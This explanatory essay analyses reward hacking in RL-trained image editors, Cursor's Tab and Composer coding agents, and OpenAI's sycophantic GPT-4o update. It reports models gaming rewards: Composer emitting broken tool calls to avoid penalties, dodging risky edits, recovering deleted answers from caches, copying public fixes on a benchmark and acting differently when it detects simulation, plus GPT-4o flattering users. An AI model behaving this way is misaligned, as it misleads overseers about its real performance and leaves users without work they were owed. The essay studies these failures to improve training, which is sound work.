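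No fixed pair of weights is likely to suit every request. Ma, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Perform Online RL for Image Editing without Editing Rewards?*, point out that the right balance between execution and preservation varies with the type of edit. Replacing a background changes most of the picture, while removing a spot should change very little. They propose replacing the editing reward with one designed for image generation. A model describes the desired result in words, including what should stay the same, and the reward checks the edited image against that description. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that text cannot fully capture identity or pixel-level preservation. For example, the description "a bowl of sweet potato fries" would also fit an image with a larger portion.

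### Black silhouettes

Zhao and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they trained an image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with instruction following as the only reward. The generator behaved as expected on detailed prompts, but when a short prompt only named some objects, it tended to draw them as black silhouettes, which matched the words but had no other visual merit. Detailed prompts leave less room for this because a silhouette would not show most of the details.

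The new reward again uses a product. With $I$ for instruction following and $Q$ for image quality, it is

$$R = I\,(0.4 + 0.6Q).$$

Suppose a silhouette scores 1.0 for following the instruction and 0 for quality, while an ordinary picture scores 0.8 and 0.7. The silhouette gets a higher reward than the ordinary picture under the old formula (1.0 versus 0.8), but a lower one under the new formula (0.40 versus 0.66). Zhao and colleagues say this change mitigated the problem, but their comparison of formulas covers only editing, and they do not report how often silhouettes appeared before and after it.

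### JarvisEvo: one model as editor and evaluator

A better formula cannot help if its input scores are wrong. In *JarvisEvo*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that a fixed reward model is vulnerable because the editor keeps changing during training and can learn to exploit the reward model's flaws. They therefore trained one model to edit photos and evaluate the results, and updated the two abilities together.

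The model, JarvisEvo, edits photographs in Adobe Lightroom. It chooses settings such as exposure and colour temperature, looks at the result and adjusts it again, for up to four steps. It then writes an assessment of its work and scores it from 1 to 5. JarvisEvo first learned to do this by imitating 150,000 examples, and then through reinforcement learning in two loops.

In the *editor loop*, the model makes four attempts at each request and scores each one. An attempt earns up to one point for correct formatting, one for valid tools and settings, and one for its win rate against the other attempts. If $s_i$ is the model's own score for attempt $i$ and $G = 4$ is the number of attempts, the win rate is

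$$R_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\mathbf{1}[s_i > s_j].$$

If the scores are 4.1, 3.8, 3.8 and 2.9, the win rates are 1, 1/3, 1/3 and 0. Adding half a point to every score would leave these win rates unchanged, so the model gains nothing by inflating all its scores equally. But an attempt's win rate can still rise if the model overrates it relative to the other three.

This would be a serious problem if training reinforced everything the model wrote in a winning attempt, including the flattering assessment. Lin and colleagues therefore leave the self-evaluation out of the update, a step they call selective loss masking, and reinforce only the reasoning about the edit and the choice of settings. This blocks the most direct way to learn self-praise, but the model can still see its earlier reasoning when it grades the photo, so praising an edit in that reasoning might raise the score and be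 reinforced.

In the *evaluator loop*, the model receives a stored photo, the request and a complete record of an edit, and it predicts the score $s^*$ in the dataset. Apart from a formatting reward and a tiny constant, it earns

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{s-s^*}{0.5}\right)^2\right).$$

A prediction that is half a point off gets a reward of 0.61, and one that is a full point off gets 0.14. A model that starts giving every edit a 5 therefore loses reward in this loop.

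Lin and colleagues call these labels human-annotated, but Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the scores and explanations and did a first round of filtering. Three people then checked each remaining example and could catch bad labels, but the labels still largely reflect Gemini's standard. They also cover stored edits rather than the editor's latest work, so if the editor learns a new way to earn undeserved scores, there may be no label to correct it.

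A final stage teaches the model to fix its mistakes. When one attempt outscored another, Gemini explained what had gone wrong in the weaker one, and the settings from the stronger one served as the correct answer. In one example, the model scored its own attempt at a soft, dreamy photo of a dog at only 2.16. Gemini explained that a strong "dehaze" setting had added contrast and that local adjustments had erased the detail in the dog's fur. The model's own scores determine which attempt counts as correct, so any errors in them carry over into this stage.

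### How good are JarvisEvo's results?

Lin and colleagues tested JarvisEvo on 800 editing requests and report that it outperformed Nano-Banana, a Google image model, by 18.95% on average. Most of this gain comes from how closely the edited pixels matched a reference edit, a measure on which JarvisEvo did about 45% better. The difference was much smaller when GPT-4o graded the edits on instruction following and image quality. On the English requests, JarvisEvo's overall grade was 8.77 and Nano-Banana's was 8.59.

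The pixel comparison is probably biased towards JarvisEvo. The reference edits were made with Lightroom settings, some by an earlier agent called JarvisArt, so a system that uses the same tools can match them more easily. More persuasive evidence comes from a study with 30 participants and 200 editing tasks, in which JarvisEvo had a win rate of 49%, against 28% for Nano-Banana.

JarvisEvo also seems to be a fairly good evaluator. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the labels on 200 test examples, compared with 0.62 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.47 for Qwen3-VL-8B, the model it was built from. But the test labels came from the same process as its training labels, which gives it an advantage over models that weren't trained on such labels.

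None of this shows that the training method reduced reward hacking. To test whether it did, Lin and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the method. The table gives each version's average pixel distance from the reference edit, where lower is better, and its overall grade from GPT-4o. None of these versions had gone through the final training stage, which focuses on fixing mistakes.

| Training | Pixel distance | GPT-4o grade |
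|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 9.97 | 8.26 |
| Both loops, with masking | 8.25 | 8.54 |
| No evaluator loop | 12.43 | 7.78 |
| No masking | 14.35 | 7.40 |
| No evaluator loop and no masking | 17.51 | 7.25 |
| Gemini's scores instead of the checked labels | 10.01 | 8.14 |
| The model's raw scores instead of win rates | 8.78 | 8.43 |

The runs without the evaluator loop provide good evidence that reward hacking occurred. The model's scores for its own work rose while GPT-4o's grade fell below its level before reinforcement learning. When masking was also removed, the self-scores approached the maximum and the edits got even worse. GPT-4o played no part in the training Lin and colleagues describe, and the pixel distance does not depend on a judge, so the agreement between these two measures makes the decline more credible. Masking also seems to matter more than the checked labels, since removing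 it did more damage.

It is less clear why the evaluator loop helps. Removing it also removes 10,000 training examples, and because the model uses the same weights to edit and to judge, practice at judging photos might directly improve its edits. An experiment could separate these effects by giving the model all the evaluation training first, then freezing a copy as the evaluator while the editor continues to learn.

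The comparison with Gemini was meant to show the danger of a fixed evaluator, but the evaluator was changing in both runs. The model's own evaluations were trained on Gemini's scores in one run and on labels from a stored set that people had checked in the other, which used the full method. Late in the Gemini run, the model's self-scores kept rising, but its edits ended up worse than with the full method. The full method's better result may have come from the human check rather than from updating the evaluator.

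Lin and colleagues also treat falling win rates as a sign of trouble, but this evidence is weaker than it looks. Every pair of attempts with different scores produces exactly one winner, so the average win rate in a group is always half the share of pairs that are not tied. If the plotted figures use the same formula, they can fall only if more pairs tie. More ties would show that the evaluator had stopped distinguishing between attempts, perhaps because all the scores were nearing 5, but not that the edits were getting worse.

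The win-rate reward made little difference. Using the model's raw scores instead lowered GPT-4o's grade only from 8.54 to 8.43, which may be due to chance. Lin and colleagues say that win rates reduce reward hacking, but the evidence they give for this comparison is about the spread of the rewards. To support the claim, they would need to show that raw scores led to a wider gap between the model's scores for its own work and an outside assessment.

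### RetouchIQ: training the evaluator on the agent's own edits

JarvisEvo's labels do not cover what the editor has recently learned to do. *RETOUCHIQ* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem directly. Its agent, RetouchIQ, also adjusts Lightroom settings, but a separate reward model judges the results. For each photo and request, the reward model writes its own criteria for a successful edit, then scores the result against them.

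A simpler reward would measure how closely the agent's edit matches one made by a person. Wu and colleagues object that many edits can satisfy the same request. If a user asks for autumn vibes, one good edit may add warmth and another may mute the greens, but comparing both with a single reference would penalise at least one.

At first, the reward model learned from pairs that each contained a real user's edit and a deliberately worsened version of it. Many of the worsened versions had only one obvious fault, such as the wrong exposure or colour temperature, while the agent's bad edits usually combined several changes. Wu and colleagues therefore replaced the worsened versions with the agent's own edits and trained the reward model to score the user's edit higher. They then alternated between training the agent and the reward model.

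This lets the system correct an exploit. If the agent finds a kind of edit that the reward model overrates, that edit can appear in the next round as the worse one in a pair. However, the method assumes that the user's edit is always better. As the agent improves, this will sometimes be false, and the reward model may learn to recognise the agent's style instead of its mistakes. The assumption is also hard to reconcile with the argument that a request can have many good answers.

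RetouchIQ was tested on 300 requests from real editing histories. For requests to improve a photo's general quality, its overall grade was 6.69 before reinforcement learning, 6.87 with a reward based on similarity to the user's edit, and 7.51 with the learned reward. For local retouching, the gains were smaller, from 6.40 to 6.51 with the similarity reward and 6.65 with the learned reward. The grades came from GLM-4.5V, which had also annotated the training data and helped create the worsened edits, so its grades and the reward model's scores may favor the same kinds of edits.

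The pixel distances are better evidence because GLM-4.5V did not produce them. On all three types of request, the agent trained with the learned reward came closer to the user's edit than the one trained for similarity to that edit. On local retouching, though, the agent with no reinforcement learning came closest. These results suggest the learned reward is useful, but they do not show whether retraining it prevents reward hacking. A direct test would be to train one agent against a frozen reward model and another against a retrained one, and have people judge both as training continues.

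### Counting missing and unintended changes

In *Scalable Minimal-Change Learning for Controllable Image Editing*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) present ARRO, a method that counts what is missing from an edit and what changed without being requested, instead of asking a judge for a grade. They tested it mainly on FLUX.1 Kontext, an editor that can regenerate any part of a photo.

For each request, the editor makes 16 candidate edits. A vision-language model compares each one with the source and lists the missing requested changes and the unintended changes separately. These lists may describe the same fault in different words or split it into several entries, so a language model merges them into one checklist for each type of fault. The vision-language model then checks every candidate against both checklists. Each candidate gets one reward equal to minus the number of missing changes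 and another equal to minus the number of unintended ones.

Automatic judges sometimes describe an error correctly but leave it out of the score. Counting listed faults helps with this, but it does not automatically stop an editor from learning to leave the photo untouched. Chen and colleagues apply GRPO's rescaling to each reward separately, then add the two with weights of 0.3 for missing changes and 0.7 for unintended ones.

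| Candidate | Missing changes | Unintended changes | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched photo | 1 | 0 | 0.42 |
| Careful edit | 0 | 1 | 0.49 |
| Average edit | 0 | 2 | −0.14 |
| Careless edit | 0 | 3 | −0.77 |

The careful edit narrowly beats the untouched photo, which beats the other two edits. If all three edits had one more unintended change, the untouched photo would come first, at 0.55 against 0.29 for the careful edit. An edit with no faults always wins, so the method works best when the editor already produces some clean edits. Chen and colleagues also discarded training requests that were trivial or that the untrained editor could not carry out, which probably helped.

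In practice, the editor did not learn to leave photos unchanged. Across four benchmarks graded by EditScore, a model that judges edits, its average grade for following the prompt rose from 6.60 to 7.35 out of 10, and its overall grade rose from 5.21 to 5.88. Its grade for consistency barely changed, from 8.36 to 8.31.

Both counts were necessary. When Chen and colleagues based the reward only on the count of missing changes, the editor altered too much and its overall grade fell to 4.09. Adding the two counts before rescaling them also lowered the grade, to 4.35.

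When the editor was rewarded only for avoiding unintended changes, it was producing pure noise after about 170 steps, not the copies of its input that we might expect from the experiment by Zhao and colleagues. Noise destroys the whole photo, yet the checking procedure found almost no unintended changes. A copy of the input would have earned the same perfect reward without any error by the judge, so the judge failed as well as the formula. The judge may have been unable to name specific changes in an image with nothing recognisable in it. In the full method, noise loses reward because the requested change is missing, but the judge may still overlook the unintended changes.

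In another experiment, Chen and colleagues trained the editor on EditScore's grades for prompt following and consistency, but EditScore's own overall grade for the editor fell from 5.21 to 3.78. This may be because the overall grade also includes visual quality, which the reward left out.

There is some evidence that ARRO reduces unwanted changes. On 600 examples, the average pixel change outside the region meant to change fell by 8.4%. However, it also fell by 6.8% for the editor trained on EditScore's grades, so most of the improvement may not depend on counting faults. The measure also doesn't capture unwanted changes inside the region, such as a nose that changes when the editor adds glasses.

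EditScore is built on a smaller model from the same Qwen3-VL family as ARRO's checking model, so the two may miss the same faults. Human comparisons partly address this concern. Ten people compared edits that OmniGen2, another editor, made to 60 photos with and without ARRO training. They preferred the version with ARRO training in 53.5% of judgements and the version without it in 28.7%. For FLUX.1 Kontext, they compared the ARRO version only with the one trained on EditScore's grades, which was a weak baseline.

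Chen and colleagues also had two people check the lists of faults. Both confirmed that 553 of 565 listed faults were visible, and they agreed on an obvious omission in only 2 of 60 groups. But this check did not measure how often the model assigned a fault to the wrong candidate, and those assignments determine the rewards. A small test with computer-generated scenes suggests that counting unintended changes is still difficult. The researchers knew the exact number in each of 20 images, and the most accurate evaluator they tried got it right for 14.

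### Limiting what the editor can do

All of these rewards depend on a judge detecting when an edit goes wrong. JarvisEvo and RetouchIQ have another protection, because they can change a photo only through a set of Lightroom controls. Adjusting exposure, contrast and colour cannot add shrimp to a dish or put the food in a new bowl, so the restriction works as a guardrail however strongly the reward favours such a change.

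The restriction has to apply to individual tools rather than to Lightroom as a whole, because Lightroom also has tools that remove objects and fill in the gap. An agent with access to those tools could erase part of a meal. Engineers would need to approve each control and limit its range.

An agent could mislead viewers even with ordinary adjustments, such as changing the colour of old lettuce to make it look fresh or hiding a burnt edge in deep shadow. The failed photo of the dog shows that exposure and contrast settings can also destroy real detail. Narrower ranges for these settings would reduce the risks, but a judge or a person would still have to decide whether the lettuce looks too green.

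Limiting an agent's tools does not stop it from leaving every control at zero and returning the photo unchanged. It also does not guarantee a good edit. In tests by Lin and colleagues, JarvisArt, which uses Lightroom, ended up further from the reference edits than Nano-Banana, which generates its own pixels. An agent with restricted tools still needs a reward that gives no credit for an unchanged photo, like the product used by Zhao and colleagues.

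Limiting an editor to Lightroom adjustments makes some useful edits impossible. The adjustments can correct a dark or yellowish photo of a meal, but they cannot replace a dirty plate or show what lies outside the frame. A company could use restricted tools for most photos and allow a generative editor only when nothing else can fix the problem. Checks for invented or missing content would then matter mainly for the photos that the generative editor changed.

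## Cursor's coding agent, trained on its users' responses

The photo editors above learned from models that graded their work. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its programming agent, Composer, partly on how users respond to it. These responses are still only a proxy for good code, though they may seem safer than a model's grades because users know what they wanted. The software that turns responses into rewards can also have loopholes, and Composer found two.

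### Tab, the simpler case

Cursor first used this kind of training on Tab, a small model that suggests the next edit while a programmer types. The programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. The model handles over 400 million requests a day, so Cursor has plenty of data on which suggestions programmers accept.

Shomil Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the method with a simplified reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a suggestion has a chance $p$ of acceptance, its expected reward is

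$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25.$$

Making a suggestion therefore raises the model's expected reward only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Below that, the model does better to suggest nothing, which is what Cursor wants, because wrong suggestions distract people. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on possible further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$), and the acceptance rate rose because users rejected fewer suggestions. For example, if users had previously accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions, they would now accept about 30 of 79, and rejections would fall from 70 to 49.

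Acceptance rate alone would be a poor target. GitHub originally optimised its coding assistant, Copilot, for the highest possible acceptance rate. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company realised this could favour many short, simple suggestions. It now also counts how many of the accepted characters stay in the code.

### Why the data must come from the current version

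Tab's training uses the same kind of update as the image generator that learned to write numbers into its pictures. The update averages over actions that the current model takes, so data from an older version can skew it. If the previous version made a certain kind of suggestion in half of all cases and the new version makes it in a tenth, the old logs contain that suggestion five times too often. Engineers can reweight old data to correct for this, but the estimates become noisy when the two versions differ a lot. Cursor instead releases each new version and collects new user responses, which took 1.5 to 2 hours per round for Tab.

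Old logs also contain no reactions to what the new version has started doing. Suppose an agent asks its user a question in 5% of requests and users like this. Repeated training on those logs might push the figure to 50%, and the logs would not show the users' irritation. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues (2026) similarly favour fresh data because training on an older version's data raises the risk of pushing a behaviour beyond the point where it helps.

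### A new version every five hours

Composer does larger jobs than Tab. It reads files, runs commands and edits code until it has finished a task. Most of its training takes place in simulated coding environments, but Jackson and colleagues point out that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. They therefore add a stage of training on real users' responses, which they call real-time RL.

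Each cycle starts with a version of Composer that is already serving users. Cursor collects billions of tokens from their interactions, converts their responses into rewards and updates the model's weights. It then runs the new version through offline tests, including CursorBench, a set of tasks from its own engineers' coding sessions. If it finds no significant regression, it deploys the new version. Each cycle takes about five hours. Users usually respond within an hour of a suggested edit, so the data comes entirely or almost entirely from the version in training.

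Rewards based on users' responses are noisy. In the Sequoia Capital podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of the infrastructure company Fireworks explains that a model can attempt the same task 16 or even 128 times in simulation, but only once with a real user. After a single failure, it is hard to tell whether the attempt was bad or the task was hard, so Cursor needs large batches of data to make progress. The model must also be good before training on users' responses begins, because people will not keep using a bad agent and giving feedback on it.

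Cursor has not published its reward, but there are some clues in how it tests changes to the software around the model. Heule and Katz, in *Continually improving our agent harness*, describe two measures. The "Keep Rate" is the share of the agent's code that remains in the user's codebase after fixed intervals. For the other measure, a language model reads the user's next messages and judges whether the user was satisfied. Pasting an error report counts as a bad sign, and moving on to the next feature as a good one.

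### The A/B test

Cursor A/B tested versions of Composer 1.5 by serving them to different users at the same time. Jackson and colleagues report that the agent's edits persisted in the codebase 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency fell by 10.3%.

Cursor doesn't report sample sizes, confidence intervals, starting values, how long the test ran or how many training cycles separated the versions. It is also unclear whether the percentages are relative changes. If they are, and one response in ten previously drew a dissatisfied follow-up, the improvement is one fewer such message in about 320 responses. That could still be valuable at Cursor's scale, but readers cannot tell how certain the improvement is.

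More seriously, an agent can raise the share of its edits that persist by avoiding risky ones. Suppose that out of 100 requests, 70 are easy and 90% of those edits persist, while 30 are risky and 50% persist. If the agent makes an edit every time, 78 edits persist. If it asks a question instead in 10 of the risky cases, it makes 90 edits and 73 persist. The rate rises from 78% to 81%, a relative gain of 4%, although users end up with five fewer lasting edits. Latency might improve too, since a question usually takes less time than an edit.

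Composer learned to avoid edits in this way at some point. Jackson and colleagues do not say whether they ran the A/B test before or after fixing the problem, or how often each version edited code. The reported gains may be real, but a count of lasting edits per request would be better evidence.

### Broken tool calls

Composer calls tools to do things such as read files or run commands. A call with the wrong format fails, and Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls from its training data. Composer learned to make a broken call on tasks where it was likely to fail, because the example would then be discarded and it would never receive a negative reward.

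Training made broken calls more common, even though they earned no reward, because the probabilities of all possible outputs must add up to 1. When training lowers the probability of one output, the others become more likely.

Suppose a successful attempt earns $+1$ and a failed one $-1$. With a chance of success $s$, an attempt earns $2s - 1$ on average. For a hard task with $s = 0.2$, that is $-0.6$, so training makes attempts less likely. Broken calls never enter the calculation, and so nothing pushes them down. If the model starts with a 98% chance of making an attempt and a 2% chance of a broken call, and each round of training halves the odds of an attempt relative to a broken call, the chance of a broken call grows as follows:

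| Rounds of training | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a broken call | 2% | 4% | 8% | 14% | 25% | 40% | 57% |

But on easy tasks, where $s$ is above 0.5, the average reward for an attempt is positive, so training makes broken calls rarer. This fits Cursor's observation that Composer emitted broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor had accidentally given Composer the same kind of option that it gave Tab on purpose, an output with zero reward, which is better than any action with a negative expected reward. Training on these rewards can produce broken calls without any intention on Composer's part, although Jackson and colleagues write that Composer emitted them "deliberately".

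Training with many attempts per task should make an agent less likely to learn to avoid hard tasks. GRPO, the algorithm described earlier for image generators, compares each attempt's reward with the average for the same prompt. If 3 of 16 attempts succeed, their positive differences from the average exactly balance the negative differences of the 13 failures, so training doesn't push the agent overall to avoid attempting the task. With only one attempt per user request, this balance is unavailable, and failure on a hard task may be treated as just a bad result. This is an inference, since Cursor has not explained how it adjusts its rewards for difficulty.

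Cursor fixed this by keeping broken tool calls in the training data as negative examples. If a broken call and a failed attempt both earn $-1$, attempting the task is better whenever the agent has any chance of success.

Other training pipelines also have to choose what to discard, and some drop attempts that exceed the maximum length. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by Cursor's research team, cites a study in which outputs grew too quickly under this rule. The broken-call mechanism could explain that result, because a failing attempt goes unpenalized if it runs past the limit. Cursor's team saw no benefit from the rule in small tests and kept the overlong attempts. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open reproduction of Tab-style training that also keeps cases with no response, recording a rejection if the user does not accept a suggestion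 within 10 seconds. This will penalize some good suggestions that users were still reading, but the model cannot gain by producing suggestions that users ignore.

Discarding data is safe when the model does not influence what gets discarded, as with a server outage. Cursor already records the information needed to identify such cases. Heule and Katz describe error categories that separate invalid arguments, which are the model's mistakes, from failures at an outside provider.

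A negative reward for the whole task may still do little to prevent an occasional bad tool call, because one error among hundreds of calls barely changes the final result. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a more precise correction that Cursor added for that model. At the point of the error, the system inserts a hint, such as a list of the available tools, which makes the model less likely to choose the wrong one. Training then moves the model's probabilities, for that turn only, towards those it had with the hint, so that it learns to choose correctly without a hint.

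### Questions instead of edits

Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made. Composer learned to ask the user a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit, because it could not be penalized for code it didn't write. Jackson and colleagues say that its rate of editing would have fallen sharply without intervention.

The same weakness led a photo editor to return its input unchanged, but a simple ban would not work here, because Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous and to avoid making too many edits. Early versions of Composer did make too many, some of them unnecessary, according to AI Engineer's *Building Cursor Composer* (2025), an account of a talk by Cursor's Lee Robinson.

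A zero reward for questions does not by itself explain such a steep fall. Under Tab's simplified reward, the model withholds suggestions with less than a 25% chance of acceptance but has no reason to withhold others. Jackson and colleagues mention "a particular quirk" in the reward that kept the incentive from ever reversing, but do not describe it.

A moving standard would have this effect, though this is only a guess at what happened. Suppose the system scores each edit against the average success rate of recent edits and always scores a question as zero. Suppose also that Composer gets five equally common kinds of task, on which its edits succeed 90%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 50% of the time. The average is 70%, so edits on the two hardest kinds score below zero and Composer starts asking questions there instead. The average for the remaining edits is then 80%, so edits on the 70% tasks now score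 below zero. Once Composer stops making those, the average rises to 85% and it stops editing on the 80% tasks too. Composer would end up editing code on only one kind of task in five, although its edits succeeded at least half the time on all of them. A reward that looks reasonable can therefore keep discouraging edits.

Cursor noticed the problem by monitoring how often Composer edited code. Someone reading individual sessions could easily miss the trend, because a single question rarely looks suspicious. Comparing each version with the previous one might also miss it. At one update every five hours, Cursor could release about 34 versions in a week. If each edited 0.5% less often than the last, the change between versions would be too small to notice, but the editing rate would fall by 16% over the week. Comparing new versions with a fixed older one would reveal the decline.

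Whether offline tests catch this hack depends on what they measure. The suite for Composer 2 includes a test of whether the model leaves code alone when the user has only asked a question. A model that had nearly stopped editing would do very well on that test, so Cursor would also need tests with clear requests, where asking a clarifying question counts as a failure.

Cursor changed the reward function and says that this stabilised the behaviour, but it has not disclosed what it changed. Setting a target for the editing rate would be risky, because Composer could meet it with trivial edits on easy tasks while still avoiding the hard ones.

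### What users notice

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in real-time RL but is also more likely to be caught. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get something done and will object if the agent fails. They add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it leads to a better model by definition.

This is true, but the condition fails in the cases that matter. Users did not expose the hack in either of Cursor's examples. People who received a broken tool call may have been annoyed, but Cursor discarded those interactions, so their annoyance could not affect training. Cursor discovered the problem with clarifying questions through its own monitoring. Users' reactions can correct the model only if the system records them and turns them into the right reward.

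The argument is strongest for failures that users can see. If a program crashes, the user will probably paste the error message into the chat or undo the edit, and training can use that response within hours. The argument is much weaker for code that looks right but has a security hole or fails on rare inputs. Such code may stay in the codebase for months while the user moves on to the next feature, which Heule and Katz treat as a strong sign of success.

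A reward based on persistence can favour an agent that writes correct code less often. For example, one version of an agent might complete 100 tasks, with correct code for 80 and visibly broken code for 20. Users would keep 80 solutions. Another version might write correct code for 75 of the same tasks, visibly broken code for 5, and code with hidden flaws for 20. If users discovered the flaws in 5 of those 20 before Cursor measured persistence, they would keep 90 solutions, and the second version would earn the higher reward. No one has shown that training changed Composer in this way, but the measures Cursor has described could not rule it out. Ratings of chat replies have a similar weakness when users cannot check an answer.

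Waiting longer before measuring persistence would catch more hidden flaws, but it conflicts with the need for fresh data. By the time someone finds a bug three weeks later, Cursor may have released about 100 newer versions. Late evidence would still be useful for testing. Cursor could use its existing tool for tracing committed code back to the request that produced it to check how often someone later had to repair the agent's work.

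Online and offline tests can partly cover each other's gaps. Naman Jain (2026), in *How we compare model quality in Cursor*, says that live experiments catch code that satisfies an automatic grader but works badly for developers. Cursor looks for consistent movement across several measures instead of relying on one. To catch code that satisfies developers but is wrong, it needs checks that do not depend on the user's impression, such as hidden tests and security reviews.

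### Leftover answers in synthetic tasks

Composer 2.5's simulated training produced different hacks. Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it did for Composer 2. In one type of task, an agent removes a feature from a working codebase, the model has to reimplement it, and the codebase's tests determine the reward.

Some of the deleted information was still available to the model. In one case, the model found a leftover cache from a Python type checker, worked out its format and recovered a deleted function's signature, which specifies the function's inputs and outputs. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode, the compiled form of a program, to reconstruct an outside library's interface. Cursor found these shortcuts by using AI agents to monitor the training.

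The resulting code may have worked, in which case a user would have had no complaint. Recovering a lost function signature from a cache would even be resourceful in ordinary programming. It is a problem in training because the model is rewarded for finding an answer when the task was meant to teach it to write one. This is less likely to happen with real requests, since nobody has already built the feature and then deleted it. That supports Cursor's case for training on real use, although doing so introduced the loopholes in data collection that Composer exploited.

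Answers that the agent can look up also distort offline tests. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Naman Jain examined SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of real programming problems whose solutions are already public. When Cursor hid the projects' later history and blocked most internet access, Composer 2.5's score fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Some of the drop may reflect the loss of legitimate help from the web, but the logs contain clear cases of copying. In one, Composer 2.5 searched the project's history, found the commit that fixed the bug, and applied it directly.

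CursorBench should suffer less from this because many of its tasks come from private code. However, Federico Cassano, the research lead for Composer 2, said in the podcast that the model can sometimes detect when it is in a simulated environment, and then tries tricks that it does not use in production. If it can also detect the offline tests, passing them is weaker evidence of how a new version will behave with users.

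## Chat assistants tuned on user ratings: OpenAI and Meta

People who rate a chatbot's reply often have less evidence of its quality than Cursor's users, who can run the code. Someone who asks whether to quit a job may like the answer immediately but learn only months later whether it was good advice. The rating measures whether the person approved of the reply, but the designers want the reply to benefit that person. OpenAI and Meta have described what happened when they trained chat assistants on such ratings.

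### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

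OpenAI trains its chat models with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. For this update it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It also believes the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. The company called this an early assessment, and neither account reports a training run without the new signal.

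Changes that look safe separately can easily fail together. Suppose the primary signal prefers a candid reply to a flattering one by 0.2 points, while two new signals each prefer the flattering reply by 0.4. If engineers try one new signal at a weight of 0.2 and leave 0.8 for the primary signal, the candid reply wins by 0.16 to 0.08. With both new signals, the primary signal's weight falls to 0.6, and the flattering reply wins by 0.16 to 0.12. (These numbers are illustrative. OpenAI has not disclosed its weights.)

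### Good numbers and a bad feeling

OpenAI's offline tests before release, including those of the model's behaviour, generally looked good, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The safety tests could block a launch, but they focused mostly on harm by malicious users, so a model that flattered ordinary users would pass them.

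The A/B test also looked good, but it could not show whether people were better off. OpenAI judges such tests by how a small group of users rate replies with a thumbs up or down, which of two replies they prefer and how much they use the product. Thumbs ratings had also just become a training reward, so good ratings in the test were partly a sign that the training had worked as intended.

The only warning came from expert testers, who talk to each new model before release. Some said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI had to weigh these few subjective doubts against good test results. It released the update because users in the A/B test liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

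The mistake is easier to see in hindsight. OpenAI does not say how often its testers feel uneasy about models that turn out to be fine. If this happens before most releases, blocking the release every time would stop many good updates. Still, the testers' doubts deserved more weight here. They concerned something that none of the metrics measured, so good results on other qualities were not evidence against them.

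OpenAI watched early usage and feedback over the weekend. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that users complained the model had become obsequious. By Sunday the company had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions included in every conversation, to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

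OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems such as deception, unreliability and unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the A/B test looks good and the only evidence of a problem is a rough measure or a tester's judgement. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process, give hands-on testing more weight and let some volunteers try certain models early. In its first account, the company said it would revise its use of feedback to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with advice that people come to regret, but users can remain satisfied with bad advice for a long time.

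### Sycophancy tests since the rollback

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reports sycophancy results from offline tests and early live tests. On a fixed set of messages that resemble real traffic, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's main chat model scored 0.052, a 64% reduction (lower is better). This is fairly close to the results of early A/B tests, where sycophantic replies were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

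OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward when it trained GPT-5. If the same grader produced the test results, the model may have learned to avoid only the kinds of flattery that the grader detects. The live measurement used a random sample of real replies, which rules out the possibility that the model behaves well only on the stored messages, but it would not reveal flattery that the grader misses. The card's section on sycophancy also gives no score that would block a release.

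OpenAI has since added tests for related problems, including a set of test conversations about emotional reliance, introduced in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* in October 2025. The later system card for GPT-5.5 Instant reports some declines on that test, none statistically significant. OpenAI also reviewed safety during the live experiments, saw no increase in undesirable replies and said it would investigate why the offline and online results differed. This is closer to what it promised in 2025, since people checked live behaviour for a specific harm as well as for popularity.

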